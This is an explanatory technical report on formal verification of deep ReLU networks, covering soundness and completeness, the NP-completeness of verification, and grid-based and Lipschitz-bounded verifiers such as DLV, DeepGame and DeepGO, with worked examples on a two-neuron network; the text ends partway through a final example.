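# Heuristics for making formal verification of deep neural networks practical, and how they trade completeness for tractability

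## What a verifier proves about a neural network, and why it cannot check everything

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The difference matters because engineers want to use neural networks in cars, aircraft and medicine, and a network that performs very well on average can still change its output after a tiny change to the input, sometimes one that a person cannot see in an image. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set meets the requirement.

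For the most common kind of network, a computer can always find an exact answer given enough time. But this can take too long, so verifiers that finish on networks of useful size take shortcuts, which differ a good deal in what they give up.

### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a simple function, the activation function, to every result. Most verification research deals with the activation function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an early verifier that could handle ReLU networks with hundreds of neurons. They write the rule for layer $i$ as

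$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the list of values in the layer, $W_i$ the table of weights and $B_i$ the list of biases. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out. Training sets the weights and biases, and the verifier treats them as constants. Without the ReLUs the whole chain would collapse into a single linear function and verification would be easy, so the difficulty comes from the bend at zero.

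A network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show most of the problems:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = a - 2b, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

For negative $x$, both neurons output zero, so $y = 0$. Between 0 and 0.5, only $a$ is active, and $y = x$. Above 0.5, both are active, and $y = x - 2(x - 0.5) = 1 - x$. The graph is flat until $x = 0$, rises to a peak of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$.

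A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a property. The input region is the set of inputs to check, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the small network, it is the interval from −1 to 1. The property is a condition that the output must meet for every input in the region. For example, property A, "$y$ is below 0.6", is true by a margin of 0.1. Property B, "$y$ is below 0.4", is false because every $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a $y$ of at least 0.4. Each of these inputs is a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the network violates the property.

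Real properties can look much like these. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes in the speed and course of the two aircraft and issues an advisory. The researchers proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

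Few tasks come with a requirement that anyone can write down so directly. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, since the standard is what a human would see in the picture. Researchers mostly fall back on local robustness, the property that a classifier keeps its label for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. In symbols, a classifier computes a score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$ and picks the class with the highest score. If it gives the input $x_0$ the label $c$, it is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\epsilon$ when

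$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon \text{ and every class } j \ne c.$$

With ten classes, the verifier must prove nine inequalities. Under a common choice of distance, each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, so the region is a box around the image.

A proof of local robustness shows that a network's label stays the same throughout a region around one image. It doesn't cover images outside that region or show that the label is correct. A network that labels every picture a cat, for example, is locally robust everywhere. Huang and colleagues connect robustness to correctness by explicitly assuming that a human observer would put every point of the region in the same class. No verifier can check this assumption, so the person who chooses the region is responsible for it.

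### Three verdicts

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier as a tool that either certifies the network or returns a counterexample. In practice, a verifier can also return "unknown", either because its method was too weak or because time ran out.

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property specification (which includes the input region) and a timeout, so the time limit is part of the problem. A typical instance is a handwritten-digit classifier with one image, one robustness radius and a few minutes to decide. The paper calls the verdicts "holds" and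 "violated". Many papers write "unsat" for "safe" and "sat" for "unsafe", because they phrase the property as a description of a counterexample and ask whether anything satisfies it.

Anyone can check an "unsafe" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, as the competition's organisers do. For property B, one run on $x = 0.5$ is enough. No run can confirm a "safe" verdict, because it covers all inputs, so whoever relies on it has to trust the verifier's reasoning and code. The organisers generally do not know the right answer to an instance beforehand. When two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. A wrong "safe" can therefore go unnoticed until another tool produces a counterexample. The scoring suggests that the field takes such errors seriously. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses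 150 points.

### Two meanings of "complete"

A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "safe" or "unsafe" on every instance. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "safe" is complete by this definition.

Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete. It is sound because no step can discard a solution, so if a counterexample exists, at least one open branch of the search still contains it. They prove completeness by giving a strategy that always finishes. The strategy splits on every ReLU until each is fixed as on or off, then runs the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, on each remaining case.

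The literature also applies "complete" to searches, which causes confusion. Some researchers treat verification as a search for counterexamples. Huang and colleagues do this in DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that explores a finite set of points around an image. They call its search complete because, under stated assumptions, it is certain to find a misclassification if one exists. In this setting, "safe" means that the search ended without finding a counterexample, so the verdict is justified only if the search is complete. A program that reports "safe" after a search that can miss counterexamples is unsound. On the small network, for example, a search that tries only $x = -1$, $0$ and $1$ gets $y = 0$ each time, and it would be wrong to conclude that property B is safe.

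Other researchers write programs that compute an upper bound on the network's output, which may be higher than the true maximum but never lower. In the small network, $a$ is at most 1 and $b$ is at least 0, so the program calculates that $y$ is at most 1, well above its real maximum of 0.5. Because 1 is not below 0.6, this bound does not prove property A, and the program returns "unknown". The method is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true property, but it is sound, so a bound of 0.59 would have proved property A. Zhang and colleagues call the typical failure of such methods a false alarm, meaning that the simplified version of the network violates the property but the network itself does not.

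*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses completeness in both senses within a few pages. It calls adversarial attacks, which look for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, "fundamentally incomplete" because a failed attack doesn't guarantee that the region is safe. It also describes bounds that are too loose to prove a true property, and uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, "to recover completeness". A reader who assumes one sense throughout will either take a failed attack as proof of safety or doubt a valid proof obtained from loose bounds.

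This report calls a search "exhaustive" if it is certain to find a counterexample whenever the region contains one, and reserves "complete" for verifiers that always reach a verdict. A search that is not exhaustive can still prove "unsafe" by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove "safe". Zhang and colleagues distinguish their verifier from ordinary testing in the same way, because testing checks one input at a time and never covers the whole region, whereas a verifier can divide the region into finitely many sub-problems and finish them all.

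### Why checking every case fails

The most direct way to prove a network "safe" would be to run it on every input in the region. This is impossible if the inputs can take any real value in an interval, because there are infinitely many of them. Digital images are finite in number, but there are still too many to check. A greyscale image from MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. If each pixel can keep its value or move one step up or down, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, a number with 375 digits.

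Going through the states of the neurons works better than going through the inputs. Once it is known for each ReLU whether its input is positive or negative, the ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and the network becomes linear. The small network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations:

| Neuron $a$ | Neuron $b$ | Inputs | Output $y$ | Largest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
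| off | off | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $0$ | 0 |
| on | off | $0 \le x \le 0.5$ | $x$ | 0.5 |
| on | on | $0.5 \le x \le 1$ | $1 - x$ | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The largest output over all cases is 0.5, so property A holds and property B fails. These four small calculations give the same answer as running the network on all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

Both neurons in this example are unstable, meaning that their input can be positive or negative within the region. Stable neurons don't need to be split into cases. If the region ran only from 0.6 to 1, both neurons would always be on and one case would be enough, which is one reason small regions are much easier to verify than large ones. In general, $k$ unstable neurons give up to $2^k$ cases. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and fifty give up to about $10^{15}$. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable,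 there would be up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

Katz and colleagues report that a general-purpose solver, given each ReLU as a choice between two alternatives, ends up going through the cases in practice too. They judge this approach usable only for very small networks. Dedicated tools before theirs had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Some combinations never occur, like the one in the last row of the table. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an upper limit on how many do. A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer divides the input space into $O(n^{(\ell-1)d})$ pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. With one input and one hidden layer, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to $n$. But the exponent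 grows with the number of inputs, so for an image with 784 pixels the limit is too large to help.

### Verification is NP-complete

A cleverer method might avoid the explosion of cases on many networks, but probably no method avoids it on all of them, because Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for one of them would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The verification question is whether the region contains a counterexample, so "yes" means "unsafe".

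The proof translates another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three literals, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. To negate a variable, it computes $1 - x$. For a clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ it computes

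$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

If all three literals are 0, the result is 0. If exactly one is 1, the ReLU receives 0 and the result is 1. If two or three are 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs 0, so the result is still 1. This cutoff at zero lets the network compute a logical "or". A final neuron adds the results of all $m$ clauses, and its output $y$ equals $m$ only if every clause is true.

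Suppose a verifier tries to prove that $y$ never reaches $m$. Any counterexample is a choice of truth values that satisfies the formula, and a "safe" verdict proves that no such choice exists. Building the network takes little time, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

There is a catch, because the inputs of a network are real numbers and nothing so far keeps them at 0 or 1. Set every input to 0.5. Each literal is then 0.5, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and $y$ equals $m$ for every formula, contradictory ones included. Katz and colleagues tried to rule this out with an extra component for each input, which computes $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for a very small $\epsilon$. They required its output to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, which was meant to force $x$ close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability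 in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does not. At $x = 2\epsilon$ both terms are zero and the requirement is met, and in fact every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and nowhere else. With the requirement that this output be zero, the translation works.

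Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had argued that a counterexample can be checked by running the network. That works only if some counterexample is short enough to write down, and they gave no limit on the number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-or-off state of each ReLU as the evidence. Given those states, the search for an input becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, and standard theory provides the missing limit on digits. The same argument shows that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a constant, so the difficulty again comes from the number of on-off combinations.

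The theorem is right, although its first published proof was not. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for simple networks, including those with a single hidden layer and a single output, and those whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). But NP-completeness describes the worst case. Training does not normally produce networks that encode logic formulas, though VNN-COMP includes some in its SAT ReLU benchmark. Heuristics rely on this difference between worst-case and typical networks. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, which shrank the space of cases by an order of magnitude or more.

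NP-completeness also leaves open how slow the worst case has to be. For that, theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. Arguments that assumed exponential time for 3-SAT have lost their support. The NP-completeness proof still stands because it translates one problem into another without assuming anything about running times. It also remains open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

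Some published lower bounds for verification relied on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues used it to show that, for a constant number of layers, deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output takes time $n^{\Omega(d)}$, which would make checking the linear pieces one by one essentially the best possible method. Because the hypothesis failed, their argument no longer proves this bound. As Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its implications false, so the bound may still be true. Froese and colleagues' proofs of NP-hardness and W-hardness did not use the hypothesis. W-hardness is a counterpart of NP-hardness for the question of whether a problem becomes easy when one quantity, here the number of inputs, is small.

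Users of verifiers will notice no difference from OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method used in today's practical SAT solvers.

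### What a shortcut can cost

Verifiers for larger networks therefore have to take shortcuts, which have different drawbacks. A shortcut may only make the proof slower, as when a poor choice of which neuron to split next leads to a thousand cases instead of ten. It may make the verifier return "unknown" on property A although property A is true. It may narrow the claim, as when the verifier correctly proves property B for inputs from −1 to 0.3, where it holds, but leaves the rest of the interval open. Or it may make a "safe" result unreliable, as when a program tries a handful of inputs, finds no $y$ of 0.4 or more, and reports property B as safe for the whole interval.

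## Checking a finite grid in place of a continuous region

The simplest way to deal with infinitely many inputs is discretisation, which means running the network on a finite number of them spaced at regular steps. On the small network, a step of 1 gives the grid −1, 0 and 1, on which the false property B ("$y$ is below 0.4") appears to hold. Halving the step adds the point 0.5, where $y = 0.5$, which violates B. But we can never tell from the outputs at grid points alone whether the step was small enough.

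A grid search therefore needs a separate argument about the space between the points. DLV assumes its steps are small enough that if two neighbouring points have the same class, so does every point between them. Later tools, some by the same researchers, instead use a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

### Manipulations and ladders

DLV defines its grid by the moves from one point to the next, called manipulations. A manipulation changes some of the values in one layer by a fixed step. These values are pixels in the input layer and neuron outputs in a hidden layer. In the tool, each selected value goes up by the step, goes down by it or stays the same, so $d$ selected values allow $3^d - 1$ manipulations.

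A ladder is a chain of manipulations that starts at the original point and ends when the next step would leave the region. Together, the ladders form a tree with a branch for every allowed manipulation at every point. The start and end of each step are opposite corners of a box, and Huang and colleagues require these boxes to cover the whole region. They call a network safe with respect to manipulations if the class stays the same along every ladder. General safety, the property users want, is stronger because it requires every point in the region to have the same class, whether or not a ladder reaches it.

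Theorem 1 of their paper states that general safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations. This holds because every point on a ladder lies in the region. Theorem 2 states that the converse holds if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. In the small network, if "violates property B" counts as a class of its own, the step from 0 to 1 is not minimal, because it passes through 0.5, which violates the property while 0 and 1 do not. Theorem 2 therefore does not apply to the grid −1, 0, 1, and the wrong verdict on property B does not contradict it.

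The definition of a minimal step has to cover every possible intermediate point. If it considered only steps of the chosen size, the step from 0 to 1 would count as minimal because no smaller step existed, and Theorem 2 would be false. But covering every point makes the premise about as hard to establish as the conclusion, because showing that a step is minimal requires showing that its box contains no point of another class, which is itself a verification problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding minimality is generally intractable for a deep network.

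*Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"*, an early decomposition.al blog post about DLV, describes the process as certain to find any adversarial input in the region without checking every point, which is true only if the steps are minimal. The post also points out that DLV's assumption about human observers is hard to interpret in hidden layers, since hardly anyone can look at a list of neuron outputs and name the class.

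### Refining the grid layer by layer

Huang and colleagues cannot confirm that the steps are minimal, so they try to make them finer as the search moves deeper into the network. If the search finds no class change in one layer, DLV chooses a region in the next layer that covers the old one, and a new set of manipulations that can reproduce the old ones. That is, when the network maps the two ends of an old step into the new layer, some sequence of new steps must lead exactly from one to the other. By Theorem 3, safety with respect to the new manipulations then implies safety with respect to the old ones. The search continues until it finds a misclassification or reaches the output layer.

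A misclassified point in a hidden layer is a counterexample only if some input produces it, and some combinations of neuron outputs cannot be produced by any input. DLV uses Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to look for an input that produces the point, and discards the point if there is none.

The paper illustrates the process with a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and it is more than 99% accurate. The region is a square of side 2 centred on (3.59, 1.11). With a step of 1, the grid has nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine have the same class, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations, although part of the square belongs to the other class.

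DLV then moves to the first hidden layer, where it selects two of the 20 neurons and varies their outputs by up to 3.6 and 3.52. It traces the new points back to the input layer, finds one with a different class, and changes its verdict to "unsafe". If DLV had stopped at the input layer, it would have declared an unsafe region safe. Refinement corrected the mistake here, but Theorem 3 guarantees only that the new search is at least as thorough as the old one, not that the grid ever becomes fine enough.

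The refinement also contains a shortcut. When the researchers made the solver reproduce the old steps exactly, it tended to choose new steps so small that the search took unacceptably long. They therefore introduced a tolerance $\varepsilon$ (Definition 9). The sequence of new steps no longer has to reach the end point of the old step. That end point only has to lie in the box between two successive points of the sequence that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

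This reintroduces the original problem, because the search may skip a point that the exact version would have tested. If that point has a different class from its neighbours, DLV can miss it. Theorem 3 assumes exact refinement, so it does not cover the version that the tool runs. The tolerance was 0.1 in the two-dimensional example and 1.0 in all the image experiments. The starting step in the image experiments was also 1.0, and each selected value could move by only one step in either direction, so the search in the starting layer tried three settings per value. A "safe" verdict from such a search covers only the points that DLV tested, and taking it for general safety relies on an unchecked assumption.

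### Limiting the change between grid points

A limit on how fast the output can change closes the gap. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The graph of the small network has slopes of 0, 1 and −1, so $K = 1$. Every point between −1 and 1 is at most 0.5 away from one of the grid points −1, 0 and 1, where the output is 0, so the output cannot exceed $0 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ anywhere between −1 and 1. This bound proves property A ("$y$ is below 0.6") with three runs of the network. It does not prove property B, because 0.5 is not below 0.4, so the program correctly returns "unknown" instead of "safe".

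Nobody can read a large network's constant off a graph, so a program has to compute it from the weights. In the small network, $a$ and $b$ each change at most as fast as $x$, so $y = a - 2b$ changes at most $1 + 2 = 3$ times as fast. This constant is valid but three times larger than necessary. With $K = 3$, the three grid points only show that $y$ is at most 1.5. An evenly spaced grid with step $\tau$ that includes the peak at 0.5 gives a bound of $0.5 + 3 \times \tau/2$. A step of 0.1 gives 0.65, which is still too high, but a step of 0.05 gives 0.575 and proves property A with 41 points. Overestimating the constant makes the check slower or inconclusive, while underestimating it can make the check report "safe" when the network is unsafe.

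Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. According to their theorem, a grid on which the class never changes proves safety if

$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\ell$ is the smallest change in the network's confidence that accompanies a change of class. The trouble is that $\ell$ is zero for a continuous network, since two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can have almost identical confidences. One of their suggestions is to estimate $\ell$ from the training and test images. That gives a positive number but no guarantee for any other image. The theorem also measures distance by adding up the changes in all inputs, and assumes that every point is within $\tau/2$ of the grid. With two inputs, the middle of a grid cell is already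 $\tau$ away from each corner, so the argument leaves out part of every cell.

A later paper with some of the same authors corrects both points. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, study the maximum safe radius $R$, the distance from an input to the nearest counterexample. Their tool, DeepGame, looks for the nearest counterexample on the grid, at distance $F$. Since this is a real counterexample, $R$ cannot be larger than $F$. The lower limit depends on how far a point can be from the grid. For $n$ inputs, that distance is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$, where

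$$d(k,\tau) = (n\,\tau^k)^{1/k}.$$

Here $k = 1$ means the sum of all changes, $k = 2$ means Euclidean distance, and $k = \infty$ means the largest single change, in which case $d = \tau$.

Now take a grid point $x$ and let $g(x)$ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. On the way to any point in the surrounding space, the confidence in the top class $t$ can fall by at most $\hbar_t \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}d$, while the confidence in a rival class $c$ can rise by at most $\hbar_c \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}d$. The class cannot change if the lead is large enough to absorb both:

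$$g(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(k,\tau)\,\max_{c \ne t}\,(\hbar_t + \hbar_c).$$

If this holds at every grid point, then $F - \tfrac{1}{2}d(k,\tau) \le R \le F$, so the grid search is off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(k,\tau)$.

If a decision boundary runs through the region, the condition fails at some grid point however small the step is, except in one borderline case. The lead is zero at the boundary, so at a nearby grid point it is at most what the Lipschitz constants allow over the distance between the two. The condition requires the lead to be at least what they allow over the longest such distance possible, so it can hold there only if the two amounts are equal. The theorem can therefore prove that a region is safe, but it hardly ever applies to a region that contains a counterexample, where an estimate of $R$ would be most informative.

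The bounds in the experiments were far apart. For one MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The lower bound corresponds to changing one pixel by about three of its 255 grey levels, and the upper bound to turning eight pixels from black to white. The algorithm calculates the lower bound for grid points, so the error of $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ must be subtracted before the bound covers the points between them. For 784 pixels the error is $14\tau$, which is less than 0.012 only if the step $\tau$ is below a quarter of a grey level.

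### Grids over a few pixels, and grids that adapt

The same idea applies when only a limited number of pixels can change. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, ask how many pixels an attacker must change to alter the class, if each changed pixel can take any value. Their tool, L0-TRE, tries $1/\epsilon$ values for each pixel in every set of $t$ pixels. They prove that the lowest confidence on the grid differs from the true minimum by at most $K$ times the distance produced by changing every input by $\epsilon/2$.

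L0-TRE finds the grid point where the confidence drops the most. If the class has not changed there, the tool reports that the image is safe against changes to $t$ pixels. This proves safety between the grid points only if the remaining lead is larger than the error, and the check as described does not make that comparison. On a network for MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, the tool reported an average safe radius of about two pixels, and the step with $t = 1$ took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

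An evenly spaced grid wastes effort where the output is nowhere near the limit. DeepGO, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska present in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, chooses each new point in the light of the earlier ones. Between two neighbouring points $x_1$ and $x_2$, a function with Lipschitz constant $K$ cannot rise above

$$\frac{f(x_1) + f(x_2)}{2} + \frac{K\,(x_2 - x_1)}{2}.$$

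These limits form a sawtooth above the graph over the whole interval. The program runs the network at the input where the highest tooth peaks, which replaces that tooth with two lower ones. It repeats this until the highest tooth is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the largest output found so far.

On the small network with $K = 3$, the program starts at −1 and 1, where the output is 0, and gets a tooth of height 3 at $x = 0$. The output there is also 0, which leaves two teeth of height 1.5, at −0.5 and 0.5. The run at 0.5 then gives $y = 0.5$, a counterexample to property B. After 13 runs, every tooth is below 0.6, which proves property A. The even grid needs 41 runs. For several inputs, DeepGO nests the procedure, so each run for the first input requires a full search over the second, and so on. The errors add up, and the paper gives an error of $2\varepsilon$ for the safety verdict.

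DeepGO also has a faster mode that puts the guarantee at risk. A smaller $K$ means lower teeth and fewer runs, so the tool can re-estimate $K$ during the search by multiplying the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring points by a factor slightly above 1. The paper argues that this is harmless because the observed slopes approach the true constant as the points fill the interval, but the program stops long before they do. On the small network, the slopes between −1, 0 and 1 are all zero, so the estimate for $K$ is zero and the teeth disappear. The program would report that $y$ never exceeds 0 and that property B is safe, the same mistake as with the plain grid.

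### How the grid grows with the number of inputs

The number of grid points is the number of values per input raised to the power of the number of inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's running time is polynomial in the radius divided by the step, but exponential in the number of inputs. The following table shows this growth for three values per input, as in the starting layer of DLV's image experiments, and for 21.

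| Inputs that vary | 3 values each | 21 values each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 9 | 441 |
| 8 | 6,561 | about $4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about $10^{374}$ | about $10^{1037}$ |

The grid step $\tau$ usually also has to shrink as the number of inputs $n$ grows. In Euclidean distance, the error $\tfrac{1}{2}d(2,\tau)$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\,\tau$, so 100 times as many inputs require a step one-tenth the size for the same error.

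Faster hardware does little to offset this growth. L0-TRE runs all its grid points through the network in one batch on a graphics processor, which made it 38 times faster on an MNIST network. With ten values per pixel, a full-size MNIST image requires 7,840 runs to check single pixels, about 31 million for pairs and about 80 billion for triples. Going from single pixels to pairs multiplies the work by almost 4,000. Ruan and colleagues checked up to three pixels on the reduced images and up to two on the full-size ones.

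The size of the network matters much less for a grid search than for methods that split on neurons. A grid search only needs to run the network and know a Lipschitz constant, so it also works with activation functions other than ReLU. On six networks with two inputs, DeepGO took about five seconds on average regardless of the number of neurons, nearly 100 times faster than Reluplex on the networks where Reluplex finished. Ruan and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper, which reported times from a more powerful computer.

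They also analysed networks with up to 19 layers, but let only eight of the 196 pixels vary. In one case, the confidence that an image showed a 0 stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% for all values of those eight pixels. No other digit could reach more than 25.64%, so changing those pixels could not change the label. This claim is much narrower than local robustness for the whole image, because the other 188 pixels stayed fixed.

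### Whether 8-bit pixels make the grid exact

Huang and colleagues defend discretisation by observing that digital images are already discrete. An ordinary image file stores each colour of a pixel in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A grid with a step of one level therefore contains every possible image in this format, and a search of the whole grid is exhaustive without a Lipschitz constant. The proof does not cover values between the levels, but it does not need to if the system receives only 8-bit images.

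The argument is correct, but it applies to a search too large to finish. If each pixel of an MNIST image can move by up to eight levels in either direction, it has 17 possible values, and the region contains about $10^{965}$ images. The DLV paper describes exploration in unit steps as exhaustive but impractical. A search with larger steps skips real images, so it again leaves open what lies between the grid points. Huang warns in his slides *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that risks may sit in "pockets" of the space, which a coarse grid can miss.

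Many networks also have inputs that are not 8-bit numbers. The ACAS Xu networks take in speeds and angles, which can have any value within a range. Pixel values can also fall between the 256 levels if software shrinks or rotates an image before it reaches the network.

Another reason the argument does not cover DLV's own image experiments is that they started in the first or second hidden layer, where the values are weighted sums of many pixels passed through an activation function. An 8-bit image can produce only finitely many of these values, but they are not evenly spaced. A grid in a hidden layer can therefore skip values that real images produce and include combinations that no image produces. DLV can discard the impossible combinations when it traces them back to the input, but it has no comparable check for the images it skipped.

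## Searching only selected dimensions, features and paths

Even a grid with three values per neuron is far too large to search in an image classifier. The first hidden layer of DLV's MNIST network has 21,632 neurons, which gives about $10^{10321}$ grid points. DLV therefore varies only some of the neurons, searches them in small groups, and usually goes through the groups in a single order. Varying fewer neurons means that a "safe" verdict covers a smaller region. Searching in groups and using a single order can make the verdict wrong, because they skip combinations within that region.

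### Choosing which neurons to vary

In the first layer that it searches, DLV keeps the neurons whose outputs lie furthest from the layer's average. If $\alpha_{x,k}(p)$ is the output of neuron $p$ in layer $k$ for the image $x$, and the layer has $n_k$ neurons, the average is

$$avg_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{p} \alpha_{x,k}(p),$$

and DLV ranks the neurons by $|\alpha_{x,k}(p) - avg_k|$. The user decides how many to keep. Each of these can move up or down by $m_p$ steps of size $s_p$, so its output never differs from the original by more than $s_p m_p$. All other neurons in the layer keep their original values. In the next layer, DLV looks at the neurons that take input from each selected neuron and picks the one furthest from the average, so that every earlier choice affects at least one neuron in the new set.

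Huang and colleagues argue that extreme outputs represent more "explicit" knowledge about the image, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried ranking neurons by derivatives, which measure how much a change in each neuron affects later layers, but this worked less well in their experiments.

The rule is a guess about where counterexamples are, so it can miss them. Suppose a layer has three neurons with outputs $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 1$, and the top class leads the runner-up by $0.1h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$, which is 0.9. If DLV can keep only one neuron, it keeps $h_1$, whose output is furthest from the average of 2. Moving $h_1$ by 1 in either direction leaves the lead between 0.8 and 1.0. Lowering $h_2$ by 1 would reduce the lead to −0.1 and change the class, but DLV doesn't check this. Its "safe" verdict is therefore true for changes to $h_1$ alone, but not for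 changes to the whole layer.

### Treating groups of neurons as independent

With 150 selected neurons and three values each, there are still about $4 \times 10^{71}$ combinations. DLV splits the neurons into groups called features. Huang and colleagues give the example of a street sign's red frame, but in their image experiments a feature is a set of five neurons. The features don't overlap, and together they make up the whole region.

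DLV relies on the assumption that features appear independently, which lets it change them one at a time in any order. If the features contain $d_1, \ldots, d_m$ neurons and each neuron has two possible values, one problem of size $2^{d_1 + \cdots + d_m}$ becomes $m$ problems of sizes $2^{d_1}, \ldots, 2^{d_m}$. For example, three groups of ten neurons have $2^{30}$ joint settings, or about a billion, but only $3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$ settings if DLV searches each group separately. In the MNIST experiment, the 150 neurons are split into 30 features with $3^5 = 243$ settings each, for a total of 7,290 settings.

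The assumption comes from research suggesting that natural images and sounds vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels or samples would allow, and that each feature varies in fewer ways still. Even if this is true of images, it doesn't show that five neurons with extreme outputs form a feature in this sense, or that a network reacts to one group in the same way whatever the values of the others. Deep networks exist largely to combine features, and even a single ReLU can make the effect of one group depend on the values of the others.

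Take two features with one neuron each, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the two neurons, each −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the lead of the top class is

$$g = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1).$$

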